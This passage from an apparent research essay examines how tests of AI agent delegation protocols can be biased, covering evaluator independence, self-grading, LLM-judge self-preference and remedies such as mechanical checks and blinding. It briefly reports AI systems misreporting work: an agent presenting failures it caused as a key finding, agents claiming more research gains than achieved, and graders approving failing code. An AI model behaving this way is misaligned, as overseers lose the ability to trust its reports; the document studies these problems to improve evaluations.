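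When a protocol is repeated, an outsider who reruns the author's kit is in the same position as the EU AI Office, and one who writes new tasks but sends them to the author to run is in the same position as Kenya. The second outsider can't check whether the author's harness contains an extra instruction to run the tests, or whether the author restarted crashed runs without reporting it. Her new tasks are an improvement on the author's, but the result still depends on trusting the author.

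The evidence comes from published documents, which can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and may omit roles that existed. Adan and colleagues also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They acknowledge that this definition partly creates the link they report between independence and control of infrastructure. They study who has authority over an evaluation, not whether its results are correct. A dependent evaluator can still get the right answer, but other people will find that answer harder to confirm.

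AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of companies' AI systems. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to be able to send the model any queries they choose and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. A delegation protocol's rules concern visible actions, so internal access matters little for testing one. An outsider who only reruns the author's kit doesn't use the freedom over scope and methods, which is much more important here. An outsider who works from the text alone could meet every condition, unless, for example, the author pays for the work and keeps the right to approve the write-up.

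Adan and colleagues object that organisations with plenty of infrastructure did most of the drafting of such standards, and that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. Of the eight evaluations with African involvement they examined to which the standard could apply, none documented all of its conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Failing AEF-1 is therefore weak evidence against a result. They also point out that access good enough for one evaluation may not last. A replicator who relies on a vendor's free credits may be unable to repeat the test when the next model comes out, which is when a protocol's users most need it repeated.

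### Whether full independence is worth the cost

It is partly right to object that full independence takes a lot of work and that easier checks already catch many errors. In its earlier badge rules, ACM called a rerun with the author's materials a weak form of confirmation but "an important first step". Griffiths reversed her first result on AGENTS.md just by repeating her own test, and in the joint exercise ordinary reading was enough to find the misnamed file.

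Short coding jobs are cheap to run, so most of the cost is people's time. The joint exercise needed about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated tools before anyone could start grading. A four-rule protocol needs far less, but someone still has to write the tasks, test them for mistakes and read the reports.

Rerunning the author's kit, however many times, cannot replace a repeat built from the text alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a protocol's apparent effect comes from a fault in the author's tasks or checking script. A rerun of the kit would succeed either way, so even ten successful reruns would leave the chance at 20%. Now suppose that a repeat from the text alone would succeed 80% of the time if the effect is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. Success would lower the chance of a fault to 3%, but failure would raise it only to 53%, because outsiders also make mistakes.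 Running the kit first therefore helps, because an outsider who has already reproduced the original result can rule out some explanations if her own version fails.

Some changes between the two take very little work. Having a new grader score the stored reports requires no new runs and addresses the risk that the author grades too leniently. An outsider can also write ten new tasks and run them in the author's harness using her own account, after checking what the harness sends to the model.

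A team that can afford only one substantial repeat would probably learn more from testing new tasks and graders in the original configuration than from testing a second vendor's model, even though users ask whether the result holds across vendors. If the effect came from the checking script, it would appear with the second vendor's model too. Models from different vendors also share enough errors that their agreement would be weak evidence.

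## Runs written and graded by the same people

Testing a protocol involves dozens of small decisions. Each can be defensible and still favour the author, so together they can bias the result a lot even if nobody cheats.

### How ordinary choices add up

Someone testing rule 3 of the running example, which requires agents to state known limitations, will naturally think of jobs that have a limitation to state, though many real jobs have none. Shaposhnikov and colleagues derived their tasks and grading criteria from the skills themselves. They work at Tessl, which runs the registry where they found the skills. They sensibly had a checking agent discard tasks whose description gave the criteria away, but the results still show only whether agents follow a skill when it is relevant, not how often it is relevant in ordinary work.

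Authors also change the harness during testing. If runs keep ending before the agent writes its report, the author may add a reminder to finish with a summary and any open problems. The reminder then does part of what rule 3 is supposed to do, and the author may have forgotten about it by the time they write up the results.

Authors also know what their text was supposed to mean. In *Does a universal harness move the needle?*, a benchmark of a harness called D.U.H., Claude Code took a file path in the prompt literally on its first run and wrote its changes into the wrong copy of the code. The harness's author rewrote the prompt, ran the agent again and disclosed this. That was reasonable for a comparison of harnesses, but in a test of a delegation protocol the error would be a result, because an agent had edited files outside its area after reading an ambiguous instruction.

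Graders have the most discretion over ambiguous runs. Suppose an author does 100 runs with the text and 100 without it. With the text, 60 clearly conform, 25 clearly fail and 15 could go either way. Without it, the counts are 40, 45 and 15.

| Treatment of ambiguous runs | With the text | Without the text | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| All left out | 71% | 47% | 24 points |
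| Passes with the text, failures without | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

What the last row describes can happen unintentionally. A grader who knows the intended answer will more easily find "I did not check the older import path" under a heading called "Known limitations", where it looks like a stated limitation, than in the middle of a paragraph, where it looks like a passing remark.

When Arjmandi's account ran out of credit, Arjmandi counted the affected runs as infrastructure failures and reran them, which is fair because the agent didn't cause the failures. But Arjmandi also reran 13 runs that crashed in Anthropic's harness, and those crashes remain unexplained. If the harness caused them, leaving them out makes its results look better than they should.

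The opposite mistake also happens. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

People who grade their own runs don't necessarily inflate the results. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' own scores on the science test GPQA with its independent runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most matched closely. But GPQA is multiple choice, so scoring it takes much less judgement than deciding whether an agent has adequately described its limitations.

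### One assistant in every role

Schmalbach gives an unusually complete account of who did what in the study of written contracts. Schmalbach wrote the study design, and a Claude-family assistant in Claude Code built the tasks, ran the agents, performed the reviews, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. The agents under test and the reviewers were also Claude models. Schmalbach had proposed the delegation contract in earlier work and so had a stake in the idea being tested.

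If the one assistant filling every role misread what a task was for, the hidden tests and the reviews could repeat the misreading, and no second person would be in a position to notice. AI systems can also overstate their own research results. In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. They achieved at most 15% of its gain but claimed more. Schmalbach's paper doesn't seem to overstate its results, since it reports plainly that the contract made no difference to correctness and that reviewers' scores for staying in scope fell slightly.

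The safeguards were good for a small study. Scripts ran the hidden tests with no model involved. The 64 reports were reshuffled and given new codes for each of three review passes, and reviewers received them in batches of eight. Every reviewer saw the same plain task description, whichever prompt the agent had received, and none saw the contract or the hidden test results. The final score was the median of three, so when one reviewer attributed a detail to the wrong patch, the other two outvoted it. Schmalbach also preserved every prompt, patch, report and review.

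These safeguards protect some results better than others. Whether a patch passes a hidden test doesn't depend on the grader's taste, and checking whether a report lists the changed files takes little judgment. Taste matters more for the sufficient-evidence score, which rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale. All three reviewers were instances of Sonnet 4.6, so using the median limits the effect of one reviewer's error but keeps any preference they share. More than 99% of random batches of eight would contain both kinds of report, and a reviewer may score a bare report lower when it appears next to a detailed one. The contract also calls for evidence, which the reviewers then score, so some increase was almost guaranteed.

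### Which biases pairing cancels

Schmalbach acknowledges that Claude reviewers may like reports by Claude agents, and replies that the paired design removes any constant bias between conditions. The study compares each contract run with a run by the same model on the same task, so the measured difference is

real difference in evidence + (bonus with the contract − bonus without it)

The reply is correct for a bias that raises both reports' scores equally. If reviewers add half a point to anything that sounds like Claude, both reports get it, and the difference between their scores stays the same.

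If reviewers favor templated reports, that bias doesn't cancel out in the comparison, because it is mostly the contract reports that use the template. Suppose reviewers add 0.3 points for tidy headings, whatever is written under them. Only 0.53 of the measured 0.83 points would then reflect better evidence. Statistical significance doesn't rule this out, since reviewers who reliably like headings would also prefer the contract report in most pairs. Schmalbach partly concedes this problem, calling it partial blinding, because a study that varies the structure of reports can't hide that structure from reviewers.

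Even a constant bonus may not cancel out when scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose an ordinary report deserves 3.4 and a contract report 4.8, and reviewers add half a point to both. The first gets 3.9, but the second can only get the maximum of 5, so the difference shrinks from 1.4 to 1.1. The average contract report scored 4.73, so this may have happened, which would make the contract look less useful than it is.

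The stored reports would allow a direct test. Someone could put the ordinary reports under the contract's headings without adding facts, rewrite the contract reports as plain paragraphs without removing facts, and have new reviewers grade all four versions. With the invented bonus of 0.3, the averages would look like this.

| Facts taken from | Plain paragraphs | Contract's headings |
|---|---|---|
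| Ordinary reports | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| Contract reports | 4.43 | 4.73 |

Length would still differ, because more facts take more words. That difference could affect the scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions.

### How strongly models favour their own family

In their own study, Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. To measure a model's bias toward its own answer, the researchers subtracted the rank it gave that answer from the average rank the other seven models gave it. If the others rank an answer 4.5 on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is 1.5 places.

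All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias persisted with and without a list of grading criteria, and naming the author of each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places. In longer conversations with a simulated patient, the bias was about half as large.

Some of this may be consistency rather than favouritism, because a model that rates a treatment highly will both recommend it and approve of the recommendation. Consistency is still a problem when testing a protocol, because a model that interprets rule 1 as permission to create test files will create them as an agent and pass them as a grader.

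Graders may also prefer their own output because it is better, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* *Who Judges Matters*, by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), shows how easily quality and bias get mixed up. In that study, graders from four open-weight families chose between pairs of answers. The Qwen grader favoured Qwen's answers over others by 16 percentage points, while the Yi grader showed almost no preference for Yi's. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different graders treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each got a 7.6-point bonus from their own family's grader. The bonus ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and accounting for human judgements of quality didn't reduce it.

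Predictability may explain much of the family effect. Graders could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this cut the effect by 61%. The evidence is correlational and comes from older models. But if graders score predictable text higher, they may also score reports with standard headings higher, which would give the contract reports a bonus that pairing doesn't cancel. Nobody has measured this on Schmalbach's reports.

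Other studies find smaller effects or none.

- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT graders were modestly more lenient towards their own family, after adjusting for each grader's strictness and each model's quality.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen grader was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
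- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable preference for any of three families.
- In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models graded selections from a shared list, which contain no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden, but the labels "self" and "other" alone moved scores up and down.

The last result fits the idea that much of the bias comes from wording, and it is a reason to hide names even though style can still reveal the author.

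Little evidence suggests that better models will solve the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee careful professional work, such as grading.

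Choosing a grader from another vendor doesn't guarantee independence either. The grader may still favour a model trained on text that it or a closely related model produced, a problem researchers call preference leakage.

A grader's bias toward its own model family affects claims about conduct more than claims about cause. The bias mostly cancels out when measuring the effect of the protocol's text, because the same model wrote the reports in both arms, but it doesn't cancel out when comparing vendors. Suppose Claude and GPT agents both state their limitations adequately in 80% of reports, and a Claude grader wrongly passes another 7% of Claude's reports. The measured rates would be 87% and 80%, a gap wider than a five-point equivalence margin.

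### A panel of three vendors

The D.U.H. benchmark uses graders from three vendors to address this problem. D.U.H. can run any vendor's models, and its author compared it with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, using the same model for both agents in each comparison. Six agents added the same feature to D.U.H.'s own code. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored each result out of 35. The author set numerical thresholds for three hypotheses before the runs, reported failed runs of other models, and published every change, log and score.

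The table shows D.U.H.'s score minus the score of the vendor's own harness.

| Model in both harnesses | Claude grader | GPT grader | Gemini grader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | +1 | +5 | +2.0 |

The panel stops one vendor's grader from deciding the result alone, but a third of each grader's bias remains in the average, so the benchmark's claim that single-provider bias "cancels on the average" is too strong. Without the Gemini grader, D.U.H.'s 2.0-point lead with Gemini falls to 0.5. Gemini wrote both submissions in that comparison, so a fixed bonus for its own work would have raised both scores equally and left the lead unchanged. Either the Gemini grader detected real merit that the other two missed, or it gave one submission a larger bonus than the other. One run in each harness isn't enough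 to tell which.

The benchmark's GPT grader scored GPT's work 4 to 5 points below the other graders' average, and Claude's work 5 to 6 points below it. The grader was therefore probably just strict, although the benchmark reports the low GPT scores as bias against the grader's own family. *CAREBench* adjusts for strictness so that it isn't mistaken for bias.

The near-ties for Claude and GPT are weak evidence that the harnesses are equally good. The Gemini grader gave all four of those submissions the full 35 points, and the Claude grader gave 35 to three of them. The author also estimates that each average could be off by 3 points either way, which is more than the 2-point difference that counts as parity.

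Even with graders from several vendors, the task came from the author's codebase, the author wrote the scoring criteria, and all three graders ran inside D.U.H. The headline claim that model choice matters over ten times as much as harness choice depends on including a weaker model that scored 9.7. Among the three vendors' models in D.U.H., scores differ by up to 6 points, three times the largest difference between harnesses.

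All three graders also missed two failing unit tests in the Codex submission, which tied for first place, because they read the code without running it. Two reviewing agents in a separate D.U.H. test made the same mistake and approved code that failed some of its tests, although a single command would have revealed the failures in either case.

### What raw records can repair

Arjmandi's harness comparison shows how good records can help an author find and fix an error. The August 2026 version reported that a neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much as Anthropic's own harness and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. Arjmandi withdrew both figures in September.

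The error was counting cached tokens twice. Vendors charge less for text they have recently cached (stored), such as the conversation that a harness resends at every turn. Anthropic's software leaves cached tokens out of its input count, so Arjmandi's program added them. The neutral harness's count already included them, but the program added them again. It recorded a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of which involved the cache, as having 1,950.

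Arjmandi had kept usage records for each turn and recalculated the costs from them. The ratios fell to between 1.3 and 1.6 for Claude and to 1.2 for GPT. For OpenAI, the corrected costs were within 4% of the amount deducted from the account. For Anthropic, more than a quarter of the spending remained unexplained, and 58 runs had left no usage record. Depending on which harness the unexplained spending came from, the Claude ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it isn't clear which harness cost more with Claude.

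The double count had also supported a mistaken conclusion. Arjmandi had tested a lower limit on the length of tool output, and the August version ruled out the limit as an explanation for the costs, partly because the cached share of input stayed at 48%. But counting cached text twice gives a share near half whenever almost all the input is cached. The archive holds only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody can check whether the 30,000-byte limit ever took effect.

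A protocol study needs equally detailed records: every request to the model, the full tool output, the agent's report, the final files, and the grader's instructions and answers. If the study keeps only the conformance rates, an outsider can't discover that the checking script missed half of the conforming reports.

### Ranking the remedies

The six remedies below are ranked by how much bias each is likely to remove from a test of a delegation protocol. This ranking is a judgement, since no study has compared all six.

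| Rank | Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mechanical checks | The grader's taste, for rules about files and commands | Mistakes in the script |
| 2 | Outside tasks | Jobs that happen to suit the rules | Biased grading |
| 3 | Human grading of a sample | Preferences that models share | People's own preferences |
| 4 | Blinding | Knowledge of which result the author wants | Recognisable style and format |
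| 5 | Graders from other families | Most of the bonus for the agent's own family | A shared liking for length or headings |
| 6 | Hypotheses fixed in advance | Choosing the measure after seeing the results | A bad measure |

Mechanical checks come first because they can settle rules 1 and 2 without anyone judging the agent's writing. But they have to examine what the agent did. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an automatic scorer gave invented trade records the same score as correct ones, 0.987, because it compared the agent's submission with the agent's own description of it. An empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

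Scripts that search an agent's messages are even less reliable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested how coding agents respond to a file of rules, using a script that searched their messages for set phrases. In 22 of 45 runs involving a destructive action, the agent had asked for confirmation in words the script didn't recognise. For rule 4, this script would have recorded such an agent as failing to stop and ask.

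A useful sample for human grading includes runs that the script passed and runs that it failed, from both arms. In that study, the first human check covered only cases that the script had flagged, so it couldn't find any that the script had missed. People later checked 70 likely misses and confirmed 68. In another check, people upheld only 12 of 16 flagged cases.

Using outside tasks is a higher priority than human grading because even perfect grading can't correct for tasks that only the protocol's author would have chosen. Having outsiders review the author's tasks takes fewer resources, but it depends on the tasks being documented. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch verified one of the eight benchmarks in its latest reviews, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

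Blinding can hide formatting as well as names. An assistant could copy the limitations from each report into a plain list, so that graders see the content without the headings. The assistant would still see the format, but personal preference affects copying less than scoring.

Changing the graders' families matters most in close comparisons between vendors. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. But 55.4% of individual verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places, so graders also need to see each pair in both orders. Graders from other families are more useful for simple factual questions than for judgements. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, classified 55 papers on evaluating agents and had models from three families repeat the work. The four raters largely agreed that 26 papers reported no chance-corrected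 measure of agreement between graders. They disagreed about whether each paper's approach to measuring agreement was adequate, finding problems in 61% to 84% of the papers.

Correcting for chance matters when most runs pass. Two graders who each pass 93% of runs at random will agree on 87% of them.

Fixing hypotheses in advance ranks last because it doesn't correct a faulty measure. Zhang and colleagues' preregistered prediction held under the scorer they had chosen, but the effect vanished when they scored the same runs against the true records. Readers must also be able to check the registration. Arjmandi's August version described the study as preregistered with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, but no registration existed. The plan was in the project's own repository, and the preregistration document in a private archive described a different comparison. Still, writing down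 the hypotheses and how ambiguous runs will be treated takes almost no effort, and in the earlier example it would prevent a 20-point effect from becoming 35.

Humans and models from other families could regrade Schmalbach's stored reports, with better blinding, without new agent runs. But there are probably too few reports to measure a small template bonus. If the gap between human and model scores for the same report has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, comparing that gap between arms of 30 reports each would estimate the bonus to within about 0.3 points. Halving that margin would take about 120 reports per arm.
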